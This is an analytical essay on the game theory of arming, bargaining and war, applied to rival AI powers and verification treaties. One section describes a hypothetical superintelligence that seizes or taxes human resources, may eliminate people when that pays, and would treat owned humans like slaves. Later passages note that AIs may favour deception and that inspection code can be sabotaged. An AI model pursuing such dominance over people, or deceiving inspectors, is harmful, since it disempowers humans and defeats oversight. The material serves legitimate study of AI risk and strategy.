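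When the outcome depends on the difference in arms, better weapons matter because the same spending buys a bigger lead. In the guns-versus-butter model with Hirshleifer's logistic rule, two equal rivals stay unarmed only if kR is 1 or less, where R is each side's resources and k is the sensitivity to a lead. With R = 50, they stay unarmed at k = 0.02. If weapons become twice as effective, k rises to 0.04 and each side puts half its resources into arms. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses the fixed-prize version and finds four kinds of equilibrium: peace, submission, insurgency and war. It identifies advances in weaponry as an important driver of conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

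Whether AI favours attackers or defenders matters more than the price of weapons. In the model where both sides guard their own output, with m = 1, arming takes 50% of resources when guarding and seizing are equally effective. That share falls to 17% when guarding is nine times as effective as seizing, and rises to 64% when the reverse is true. So a strong advantage for defenders would reduce arming much more than an equally strong advantage for attackers would increase it.

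Drone warfare leaves it unclear whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. A swarm can protect territory by destroying an advancing tank column, but it can also destroy a power station behind the lines. Cyber conflict is just as ambiguous, because an AI that is good at finding software flaws can help owners repair them or help intruders get in. Defenders should benefit if owners can search their own code first and install repairs quickly, since each repair protects every machine that receives it. But if repairs take weeks and break-ins take hours, attackers benefit, and one flaw may let them into thousands of identical systems at once.

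AI could change the contestable share even if it doesn't change the balance of attack and defence. Much of an AI power's wealth might be software and knowledge. A thief who copies a trained model doesn't take it away from its owner, although the owner may lose an advantage over competitors. Data centres and power plants are easier to take away, but only if they survive the fighting and their owner can't disable them. A power that could make its assets worthless to a captor would reduce θ, which would give both sides less reason to arm.

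### Copies and the number of rivals

Copying an AI system is much easier than raising and training a person, so the number of AI actors could become very large. The formula depends on how many of them have separate aims. A million copies that all work toward one goal count as one rival, but a company that sells the same model to a thousand owners who want different things may create a thousand rivals.

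Suppose total resources are fixed at 100 units, all of them contestable, and m is 1. Two equal rivals leave 50 units for production. If each splits into five factions with nothing in common, the ten rivals leave 10 units.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that alliances, by contrast, tend to make conflict less severe, even when members also compete with one another over what the group wins. If members could commit in advance to a rule for sharing the winnings, larger groups would mean less conflict, and the best arrangement would be one group containing everybody. Without such commitments, managing disputes inside the group uses up resources, which usually keeps a single group from forming. N would be lower if AIs could make binding agreements with each other or verify that their goals match, and higher if copies of a model drifted apart as they learned from different work.

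These effects are much smaller when θ is small. With m = 1 and θ = 0.1, going from two rivals to ten raises the loss from 5% to 9%.

### Growth that lets a leader pull away

The number of comparable rivals could also fall if one outgrows the rest. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, models two economic blocs after one has taken an early lead in AGI. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. These gaps can widen one another, because better AI is worth using more widely, wide use produces experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage if, without a large outside shock, no feasible policy would let the follower restore the balance in the time that matters.

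Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, since nobody knows the true values, and two patterns kept appearing. In one, technology spread to the follower and the early lead faded. In the other, feedback passed a threshold and even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Reinvesting the profits from ordinary use could be enough to cause this, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. A follower did much better by acting while the gap was still small.

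The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that the systems work reliably under their owners' control. It covers production and investment but not arming. Guns versus butter suggests how much that omission could matter. Suppose two powers have 50 units each, m is 1, everything is contestable, and the leader adds another 50 units. Its expected income rises by only 12.5, because extra arming uses up half of the addition and the follower gets half of what is left. With θ = 0.1, the leader keeps about 46 of the 50. So the feedback that Sytsma describes needs fairly secure property to work at full strength, because a follower that can seize or extort a large part of the leader's gains slows the leader's growth.

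If a leader does pull away, the waste falls, but slowly. With m = 1 and θ = 1, arming takes half of all resources until the weaker side's share of the total drops below a quarter. After that, the weaker side spends everything it has, and the share of all resources that goes into arms is the square root of the weaker side's share:

| Weaker side's share of all resources | Share of all resources spent on arms |
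|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% |

Sytsma treats a hundredfold gap in income as a severe case. If resources were that unequal, the two sides would still spend a tenth of their combined resources on arms. The weaker side would end up with about nine times its original resources, which is hard to believe when its rival is so much stronger. Tullock's formula probably overstates what very small forces can achieve, so the stronger side might spend less in practice.

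Growth that both sides share doesn't solve the problem either. Under Tullock's formula, rivals who become ten times as rich spend the same fraction on arms as before. Under the logistic rule, the fraction rises, because once two equal rivals have started to arm, each keeps 1/k units for production however rich it becomes and spends the rest on arms. With k = 0.04, a power with 50 units would spend half of them on arms, and a power with 500 would spend 95%. This result assumes that a lead of ten units matters as much between large powers as between small ones. If a lead of that size matters less as forces grow, the share spent on arms needn't rise.

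### A superintelligence that takes less than it could

Even an AI too strong for anyone to resist might not take everything. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers a superintelligence that wants resources, for example people's zinc to make paperclips, and gives no weight to human welfare.

The AI prefers to buy the zinc if people can punish theft, for instance by cutting off its electricity, and would lose less from punishing it than from the theft. If the AI is too strong to punish but other superintelligences are nearby, people can threaten to move their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI will then take only some of the zinc, so that they stay.

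The case with no rivals is the most relevant to a singleton. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an encompassing interest, which a ruler has when its own income depends on how much its subjects produce. The AI can seize everything now and get S, but people then have little reason to produce, and it gets only a small amount, s, in each later period. Or it can tax them and get T in every period. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of income in the next period compared with a unit now. Taxing is worth T/(1 − δ) in total, and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI taxes if

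δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 10, this requires δ to be at least 0.44. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 600 and seizing is worth 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

People keep some leverage even when the AI has only one chance to take from them. They can refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays in advance, since it can't seize goods that don't exist yet. It will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

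All three protections work only if the AI gains more from people's future work than from replacing them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others. An AI busy with interstellar engineering might leave zinc production to people. But people also use land, energy and materials. Suppose the AI could remove them and earn 70 per period from the same land with its own machines. Then s is 70, more than the 60 it would get from taxes, so it would not spare them however patient it was.

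Long life doesn't guarantee patience either. If an AI can double its resources every year by investing them, a unit next year is worth only half a unit now, so it behaves as if δ were 0.5. If it can triple them, δ is effectively 0.33, below the 0.44 needed in the example, and it takes everything immediately. People would avoid this only if their own output grew fast enough to make waiting worthwhile for the AI.

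The same reasoning should apply to a dominant AI and its weaker AI rivals, but it would protect the weaker AIs less than it protects people, because a dominant AI that can run copies of itself on a rival's computers may lose no output by replacing the rival.

Where the argument holds, it is a stronger reason to expect little waste than to expect the victims to be protected. A tax transfers output without destroying it, so little value has to be lost under the measure used for conflict. Thompson accepts that the same logic covers slavery. A patient AI that owned people would feed, treat and educate them to the extent that this made them more productive.

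## When rivals settle, what an armed peace costs, and why they fight anyway

Rivals who have armed can still negotiate a division of the prize and save whatever a war would have destroyed. How much room they have for a deal depends on how much they would lose by fighting.

### The bargaining range

Let the prize be worth 1. If the rivals fight, side 1 wins everything with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of the prize. Side 1 expects p − c₁ from war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that. Side 2 expects 1 − p − c₂, so it prefers any deal that leaves side 1 with less than p + c₂. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war if side 1's share, x, satisfies

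p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

These deals make up the bargaining range. Its width is c₁ + c₂, the sum of both sides' war costs.

Fearon gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If one of them had an 80% chance of winning, that person would hold out for more than $60, and the other would accept anything above zero. The range of splits that both prefer to fighting would shift but still be $40 wide.

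The range of splits that both sides prefer to war depends on the cost of war relative to the prize. If a war costs each side 10 units, the range covers 20% of a prize worth 100 but only 2% of a prize worth 1,000, so a small disagreement about who would win could leave no split that both sides would accept. If war instead destroys a fixed share of the prize, the range doesn't narrow as the prize grows. When a share φ survives and side 1 wins with probability p, side 1 expects pφ from fighting and side 2 expects (1 − p)φ, so the range is 1 − φ wide. With φ = 0.8 and even odds, both sides would accept any split that gives each of them between 40% and 60%.

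The formula doesn't determine which of these deals the rivals will choose. If one side can make a final offer and knows the other's losses from war, it can offer just enough to prevent a war and keep everything that peace saves. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that such a side would rather make this offer than fight, however large the concession has to be.

In *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, Skaperdas (2006) lists reasons to settle that would apply even if war destroyed nothing. One is that most people dislike risk, and war is a gamble. Suppose value rises with the square root of resources, and the rivals own nothing except what they win. An even chance of winning 100 units is then worth the same to each side as a certain 25, so each would prefer any certain share above 25 to fighting.

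Diminishing returns have a similar effect. Suppose two AI powers fight over 100 units of electricity, each has 25 units of chips, and each side's output is the square root of the product of its electricity and chips. If one side takes all the electricity, it produces 50 and the other produces nothing. If they split the electricity equally, each produces about 35, for a total of about 71. The winner of a war would have more electricity than its chips could use well.

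Electricity and chips are also complementary goods, because each is worth more to an owner who has plenty of the other. If one side ends up with most of the electricity and the other with most of the chips, both can gain by trading. But Skaperdas notes that larger gains from a deal can encourage both sides to arm more heavily before they negotiate.

### What an armed peace costs

A deal avoids the destruction of war, but the rivals may still pay for the weapons that give them a strong position in the talks. In Skaperdas's model, they first choose how much to arm. Each then decides whether to fight or talk, and war follows unless both choose to talk. Nobody can enforce a limit on arms. If they do settle, side 1's share of the prize is

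γ × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) + (1 − γ)/2

where x₁ and x₂ are the two sides' arms. The division weight, γ, is how far relative arms, as opposed to an equal split, decide who gets what. When γ is 0, each side gets half whatever it has spent. When γ is 1, each side's share equals its chance of winning a war under Tullock's formula with m = 1.

By the same reasoning as in the fixed-prize contest, equal rivals spend γV/4 each, or γV/2 between them. Rivals who expect to fight can win only the part of the prize that survives, so each spends φV/4.

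Let V be 100 and φ be 0.8. If the rivals fight, they spend 20 each on arms and the war destroys another 20, so they lose 60% of the prize. If they settle with γ = 0.8, they still spend 20 each but destroy nothing, so they lose 40%. If both know they will split the prize equally whatever happens, γ is 0, neither side arms, and they lose nothing.

Skaperdas considers γ = φ the best-justified case in economic theory. Under the usual models of bargaining between equals, each side gets what it could expect from war plus half of what peace saves. Side 1's share is then pφ + (1 − φ)/2, the formula above with γ = φ, so arms influence only the division of what would survive a war.

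| Surviving share (φ) | Share of prize lost in a war | Share lost in a settlement with γ = φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% |

So the more destructive a war would be, the less an armed peace wastes. Although precise weapons that spared the prize would make war less wasteful, they would increase the waste in an armed peace, because each side could gain more by threatening to use them. This waste also depends on decisiveness, m. With φ = 0.8 and Hwang's seventeenth-century estimate of m = 0.70, an armed peace would waste 28% of the prize instead of 40%.

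Settling helps less when the rivals also have to produce what they divide. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's guns-versus-butter model, with m = 1, φ = 0.8 and all output contestable, each side puts 44% of its resources into arms under this kind of settlement. If the rivals expected war, they would put in 50% and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the rest, so they would lose 60% in total, as before. If only a tenth of output were contestable, they would lose about 4% under the settlement.

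An equal split without arms is the best outcome for both sides together, but it is fragile when war would leave most of the prize intact. With φ = 0.8, a side that bought a few weapons and attacked an unarmed rival would get 80 instead of 50. To deter this attack, each side needs at least 5 units of arms, which is what it would buy if γ were 0.2. An attacker facing 5 units would do best to spend 15 on arms, which would let it win three quarters of the time and end up with 45 on average. It would get the same 45 by keeping 5 units of arms and splitting the prize. So if only self-interest held these rivals back, they would have to spend at least 10% of the prize on arms to keep the peace. If war destroyed half the prize or more, a surprise attack would gain nothing, and both could safely stay unarmed.

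Norms can lower γ. Equal rivals each get half the prize at any value of γ, so a custom of ignoring threats would save both money without changing their shares. Skaperdas concludes that norms matter even among states that answer to no higher authority. Garfinkel and Skaperdas agree that diplomacy and institutions could replace much of the spending on arms, but they expect weapons to remain as a last resort.

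For any γ up to 1, the settlement loses less than the war. In this model, an armed peace is worse than war only if γ is above 2 − φ, which means that a lead in arms counts for more in the negotiations than it would if the rivals divided the stakes once, according to their odds of victory. That can happen when the rivals expect to bargain repeatedly.

### Why private information leads to war

War can still happen when each side knows something the other doesn't, such as how good its army is or how much it would suffer in a war. Both would gain by sharing such facts if they could believe each other. But Fearon argues that each side also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. If a side could get a better offer just by saying it would fight, it would say so whether or not it was true, and its rival would learn nothing from the statement.

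In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its threats more believable by mobilising troops, which a bluffer might not dare to do, but mobilising brings a real risk of war.

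A state may also keep quiet because the truth would help its enemy. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, and the Russians might have offered more if they had known what Japan knew. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made victory less likely.

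A worked example shows how much value rivals could lose in this way. Two sides with even odds of winning a war bargain over a prize worth 100. War would cost side 1 exactly 10 and side 2 between 0 and 30, with every amount equally likely. Only side 2 knows its own cost. Side 1 makes one final offer, and side 2 accepts it or fights.

If side 1 demands 50, side 2 always accepts. If it demands 60, side 2 gets 40 by accepting and 50 minus its war cost by fighting, so it fights when its cost is below 10, which happens one time in three. Side 1 then gets 60 two thirds of the time and expects 40 from war the other third, for an average of 53.3. Demanding 55 or 65 would bring it only 52.5, so 60 is its best choice, even though it knows that war may follow.

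When war happens, side 1 loses 10 from the fighting and side 2 loses an average of 5. War happens a third of the time, so the expected loss is a third of 15, or 5% of the prize. If side 1 had known how much side 2 would lose by fighting, it would have demanded the most that side 2 would accept without a war, and nothing would have been lost to fighting.

In this example, the risk of war carries an expected loss of 5% of the prize, while an armed peace with γ = 0.8 and m = 1 loses 40%. Changing side 1's cost of war can't raise the expected loss above 5%, because a higher cost makes side 1 more careful and a lower cost reduces the loss from each war. Doubling all the costs of war would double the expected loss to 10%, and if m were 0.1, arming would lose only 4%. Rivals may also suffer both losses, since they can arm for a negotiation and then misjudge each other in it.

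Nobody in the example can predict whether this particular dispute will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* makes the same point about Fearon's theory in general. His conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why one dispute led to war and another didn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Uncertainty and differing beliefs

Rivals can fail to find a safe deal even when neither has secrets. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, Taylor (2024) models a government that proposes a division of the country's resources to a rebel group. A random shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, both sides see the result, and either can start a war.

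To guarantee peace, a division has to satisfy the rebels when they are strongest and the government when the rebels are weakest. Suppose the resources are worth 100, φ is 0.8, and the rebels' chance of winning could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The rebels expect 48 from a war when they are strongest, and the government expects 56 when the rebels are weakest. These add up to 104, so no division can satisfy both. In general, a safe division exists only if the chance of winning varies by no more than (1 − φ)/φ, which is 25 percentage points here.

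A government that can guarantee peace with rebels may still choose not to. Taylor finds that it offers the rebels a division they are sure to accept when uncertainty is low, but gambles on a smaller offer when uncertainty is high. Inspections and monitoring, such as those in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, can help by reducing uncertainty, but they add little once the government prefers the safe offer.

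The two sides might also disagree about the odds. In Fearon's $100 example, if each side is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split can give both that much. Smaller disagreements need not prevent a deal. Suppose war would cost each side 10% of the prize. They can still agree if each puts its own chance of winning at 55%, but not if each puts it at 65%, because their combined overconfidence of 30 percentage points is then greater than the combined war costs of 20%.

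Economists often assume that rational people with the same information reach the same beliefs. If so, disagreements about strength result from private information. Skaperdas replies that this assumes people can share everything they know without effort. People with very different experiences often can't. The theory of private information also predicts that leaders will lower their estimate of their own military chances because an enemy refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He therefore suggests that honest mistakes about a complicated world might cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do.

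### Promises that would not last

Ignorance of the other side is a poor explanation for long wars. Each side learns a lot about the other in the first few years of fighting, yet Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Learning more can even lead to war. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted. As his aims became clearer, it decided it would rather fight than satisfy him.

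Even when rivals know everything about each other, a deal that both prefer to war can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year, φ is 0.8, and side 1's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 30% to 60%. If side 2 attacks now, it expects 56 a year from then on. If it waits, side 1 will be able to expect 48 a year from war and will insist on at least that much, leaving side 2 at most 52.

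Side 1 expects only 24 a year from a war, so it would promise 57 a year to side 2 to prevent an attack now. But nothing would force side 1 to keep this promise once it was stronger, so side 2 attacks. Fearon stresses that a declining power may attack even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it later, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once it was weaker.

Powell shows that very patient rivals will fight if the coming change in the odds is larger than (1 − φ)/φ, which is again 25 percentage points when φ is 0.8. If a unit of income next year is worth only 0.9 units now, the limit in this example rises to 31 points, because side 1 can make a useful part of the necessary concessions by giving up everything this year. A slower change gives the rising side more time to make concessions. It may even want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Fearon sees this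 in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its neighbours gain some too.

A first-strike advantage causes a similar problem. If each side would win 65% of the wars it started, each could expect 52 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 gives both 52. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself, because the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. But it narrows the bargaining range, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

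Sometimes the prize itself makes whoever holds it stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. But in Powell's version of the model, a single concession is certain to cause war only if it shifts the odds by more than the same 25 points. If rivals can hand over a prize in small pieces, they can adjust the deal as they go.

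A government or company may also fight because its leaders can't trust their opponents at home. Suppose the leaders receive everything their side gets for as long as they hold power. They have an 80% chance of staying in power after a victory, but only a 50% chance if they settle. With even odds of winning and φ = 0.8, they expect 32 from war, so they need a settlement worth at least 64 to do as well, but the other side won't give up more than 60. Their opponents at home would gain from peace and could pay the leaders to accept it, but the leaders can't rely on being paid once they lose power.

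### Prizes that are worth more whole

Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but doubts that it often does, because one side can usually pay the other to give up its claim. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Skaperdas adds that payment may fail if one side has no money to offer or the other won't trade the prize for anything.

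Even without payments, rivals could draw lots for a prize they can't divide. If two equal sides flip a coin for a prize of 100, each expects 50, compared with 40 from a war in which φ is 0.8. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 40 by starting a war, so Powell counts indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

A prize can also be divisible but lose value when split. This happens with increasing returns, where doubling the size of something more than doubles its value. Skaperdas gives the example of a river plain whose irrigation and transport work better under one state. If value rises with the square of the share, half of a prize worth 100 is worth only 25, so each side would rather fight for the whole, which has an expected value of 40. Rivals with projects that worked only on a huge scale would face this problem unless one could buy the other out.

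Skaperdas knows of no evidence that leaders enjoy risk more than other people do, and he doubts that a taste for risk has caused many wars. Hatred could matter more, because rivals who can't bear to negotiate with each other may commit themselves to fighting before talks can begin.

### When a long future favours war

Rivals who expect to arm against each other for a long time may prefer war, because a decisive victory would end the need to keep paying for arms. This can be true even if they have no secrets from each other, their odds of winning aren't about to change, and they could divide the prize.

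Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this with only two periods. Suppose the prize yields 100 in each period, m is 1, φ is 0.8, and the rivals care equally about both periods. Once they have bought their first arms, peace gives each side 50 now and 30 later, after it has spent another 20 on arms. War gives each side an even chance of winning 80 now and 80 later. Either way, each side expects 80 in total. If war destroyed less than a fifth of the prize, both would prefer to fight.

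Skaperdas extends the argument to rivals who face each other indefinitely. If they keep the peace, they divide V every year and must arm every year to protect their bargaining positions. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize for good and never has to arm again, but the prize yields only φV a year from then on. Let δ be the value now of a unit of income next year. In equilibrium, each side's spending on arms is

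φV ÷ [4(1 − δ)]

Rivals who fight spend this once. Rivals who keep the peace spend it every year. The amount rises with δ because a victor would win the prize for all future years, so a small lead in arms is worth a great deal in the negotiations. Once both sides have armed, they fight if

φ/(1 − φ) > 2(1 − δ)/δ

If φ is 0.8, the left side is 4, and the condition holds whenever δ is above 1/3. For example, if V is 100 and δ is 0.5, each side spends 40 on arms. After arming, a side that keeps the peace gets 50 this year and a net 10 in every later year, worth 60 in total. War gives it an even chance of getting 80 a year permanently, worth 80, so both sides choose war. In the long run, an armed peace would use up 80% of what the prize yields, while war, including the arms bought for it, loses 60% of the prize's total value.

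This is the earlier case in which γ is above 2 − φ. In the long-run model, γ equals φ/(1 − δ). In the example, γ is 1.6 and 2 − φ is 1.2.

| Surviving share (φ) | Rivals fight if δ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 |

Taken literally, the model predicts war between almost any two patient rivals. If δ is 0.95, they fight even when war destroys 90% of the prize. The model also predicts absurdly high arms spending. With φ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, each side would spend 200 a year on arms to defend its half of a prize that yields 100 a year. This happens because arms in the model last only one year but a victory lasts for good, so the whole future depends on each year's spending.

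A milder version of the argument holds without this feature. Suppose each side spends only 20 a year on arms, as in the single-period model with φ = 0.8. Arming then uses up 40% of the prize every year in peacetime, while war destroys 20% of it every year but ends the arming. The rivals would fight if δ were above 0.5. But when each side spends φV/4 a year, rivals will never choose war if it would destroy more than a third of the prize, however patient they are.

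People usually expect patience to promote peace. Thompson argues that a patient superintelligence would tax people instead of robbing them. Game theorists have shown that players who meet repeatedly can cooperate if they care enough about the future, because a player who cheats today can lose the other's cooperation later. Skaperdas answers that this result shows only that cooperation is possible. Rivals would need considerable trust to rely on it, and a war might leave the victim unable to retaliate.

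The two world wars give some support to the long-run argument. By the time the First World War had reached a stalemate in the trenches, both sides knew a lot about each other's strength and were suffering terrible losses, yet they fought on. Skaperdas thinks the hope of lasting dominance helps explain this. In the Second World War, the Allies wanted to defeat Germany and Japan so thoroughly that neither could regain its power. These cases fit the model, but they don't rule out hatred, pride or misjudgement as causes.

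According to Powell, President Eisenhower appears to have considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1953 as an alternative to paying for deterrence indefinitely. The United States chose to keep paying, perhaps because of the prospect of nuclear destruction. In the model, peace is more attractive when little would survive a war.

Skaperdas's case for war depends on the rivals being unable to agree to stop arming. If each could check what the other was building and reliably punish a breach, they could divide the prize without arming or fighting, however long they expected to coexist. An important question for a multipolar world is therefore whether AI systems could make such agreements more easily than states do.

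## Whether advanced AI would make bargaining easier or harder

Rivals who would both lose by fighting may still fight if they disagree about their relative strength, or if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. AI could ease both problems, because it could give each side more information about the other and might carry out commitments that governments would break. But it could also give both sides more to hide and less time to negotiate.

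### Measuring strength and proving it

AI is harder for spies to count than planes and missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Both sides could then expect to win, which may leave no deal that both would accept.

AI might also improve the estimates, since it may be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human judgement. But a good estimate doesn't help a side that can't reveal why it is strong. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of the United States, which would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy.

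Suppose the prize is worth 100 and φ, the share that would survive a war, is 0.8. Side 1 has a secret weapon that gives it an 80% chance of winning, but its rival thinks the odds are even. Side 1 expects 64 from war. The rival expects 40, so it will concede at most 60, and they fight. If side 1 reveals the weapon, the rival finds a countermeasure and side 1's chance falls to 60%. A settlement that split the savings from peace equally would then give side 1 only 58, so it prefers to keep its secret and fight. If side 1 could prove its 80% chance without revealing the weapon, an equal split of the savings would give it 74 and the rival 26, which is more than the 16 the rival could really expect from war.

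Cryptographers already have a tool of this kind, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that such methods might one day let states release only the facts that matter for bargaining. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, similarly argues that new verification tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. However, a claim about a state's chance of winning a war is much vaguer than the claims such proofs handle today.

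Disclosure can prevent war even if many rivals keep their secrets. In the earlier example of private information, side 2 would lose between 0 and 30 in a war, only side 2 knew the amount, and the risk of war carried an expected loss of 5% of the prize. If side 2 can now prove its figure and does so whenever it is below 10, side 1 can respond with an offer just good enough for side 2 to accept. If side 2 stays silent, side 1 can safely demand 60, because side 2 would lose at least 10 by fighting. This eliminates the expected loss, but side 1 gets the whole saving, so side 2 has no reason to disclose its figure unless side 1 offers it a share.

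Clifton and colleagues doubt that even very capable AIs could always disclose what they need to. An AI that opens itself to inspection may reveal its weaknesses along with its strengths.

### Treaties that machines enforce

States usually have no enforcer above them, but some have created one. The American states handed control of their military power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up part of their sovereignty.

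The optimistic case is that rival powers could hand control of their weapons to an AI they all trusted. Their existing AI systems would negotiate, inspect one another's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and jointly train this successor. Each power would give up its own means of force in return for a guaranteed share of the future. An AI might follow the same rules indefinitely, which no human institution can promise. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more modest version, in which a state's AI agents carry out its instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty.

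The AIs must be able to construct such a deal, and leaders must be willing to let them negotiate it and to trust the result. A deal is also easier to reach if neither side sees the other's losses as good in themselves.

A disarmament treaty can be worth signing even if inspection is imperfect. In an armed peace with m = 1 and γ = φ = 0.8, each of two equal rivals nets 30 from a prize of 100. If they disarmed under a treaty, each would get 50. Even with a 30% chance that its rival would cheat and leave it with nothing, each would expect 35. Signing would be better than staying armed as long as that chance was below 40%.

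The margin is this wide only because arming uses up so much of the rivals' resources in the example. The less arming wastes, the weaker the case for giving it up. When rivals can seize just a tenth of each other's output, an armed peace uses up about 4% of their resources. If a cheat could still take everything once its rival had disarmed, the treaty would have to be at least 96% reliable.

Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements, but doubts that either side could be sure the other hadn't sabotaged them. A 2015 programming competition shows how hard sabotage can be to detect. Contestants wrote software for inspectors to check whether an object was a real nuclear weapon. The code had to approve fakes but look sound to expert judges, and the winning program could approve an object that contained very little nuclear material.

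Some writers expect advanced AIs to prove they will keep their word by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if these AIs resemble today's machine learning systems, they may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. The AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent, but technology could also favour deception.

A deposit in escrow is a simpler safeguard. A third party keeps the money and hands it over if the depositor breaks the deal. Jon Hovi and collaborators proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi thinks it could work for peace treaties too. In the earlier case, a rising power's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 60%. To prevent an attack, it promises its rival 57 of the 100 units the prize yields each year and keeps 43. Once it is stronger, it could expect 48 a year from war, so a deposit worth more than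 5 a year would remove the temptation to break the deal, provided the rising power couldn't seize the deposit as well.

### When power shifts too fast

If AI were going to raise the rising power's chance of winning a war to 95%, that power could expect 76 a year from war, and the deposit would have to be worth more than 33 a year. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rapid growth could also make a sum that seems huge today trivial by the time it is needed.

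Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure countries that fear it will use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Public promises are easy to break, because American voters might not punish a leader who broke one made to an enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to do so. Even if the present government meant well, its successors might not, or its own aims could change once domination was within reach.

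The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If a year's delay reduces the value of income by a tenth, and the rising power's chance of winning goes from 30% to 95%, its rival can expect 56 a year by attacking now but will eventually get at most 24 a year if it waits. The rising power can try to make up the difference by giving its rival the entire 100 each year during the rise. If the rise takes six years at a steady pace, these concessions make waiting worth 60 a year, and both sides prefer peace throughout. If it takes one year, waiting is worth only 32 a year, and the rival attacks.

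An enforceable treaty would solve this problem however fast power shifted, since both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave the rising power between 24 and 44. But they would need it before the shift began. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, the commitment problem is particularly severe for AI because the first country to build superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it impose its will on everyone else.

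Leaders who might be hopelessly behind within months have strong reasons to negotiate, as optimists argue, but also to attack. Which they choose depends on whether AI that can be trusted to enforce agreements arrives before the dangerous shift in power. The same progress in AI could bring both the enforcement and the shift.

Verification may help during only part of the race. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), checks on research slow the race during development but create instability in the final "breakout" stage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and suggests alternatives, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

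Uncertainty could make reassurance easier. A country has to fear destruction only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States will get one, and the United States would use it to destroy that country. If the country gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of destruction is 12.5%. Persuading it that the last condition has only a 25% chance would halve the danger, which might be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions after which the United States would find it very hard or impossible to destroy its rivals. They think full reassurance would be difficult if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power.

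### Skilled bargainers who cannot agree

Rivals can also fail to agree because they have too many possible deals to choose from. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to settle the Cuban missile crisis even if both had been superintelligent. Intelligence helps a bargainer find deals that are better than war, but it doesn't determine which of those deals is fair.

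If side 1 has a 70% chance of winning and φ is 0.8, both sides prefer any deal that gives side 1 between 56 and 76 out of 100 to fighting. Dividing the savings from peace equally gives side 1 66, while dividing the prize according to strength gives it 70. Both rules are reasonable, but if side 1 insists on 70 and side 2 refuses to concede more than 66, they fight over a difference of 4 units and destroy 20 units in the process.

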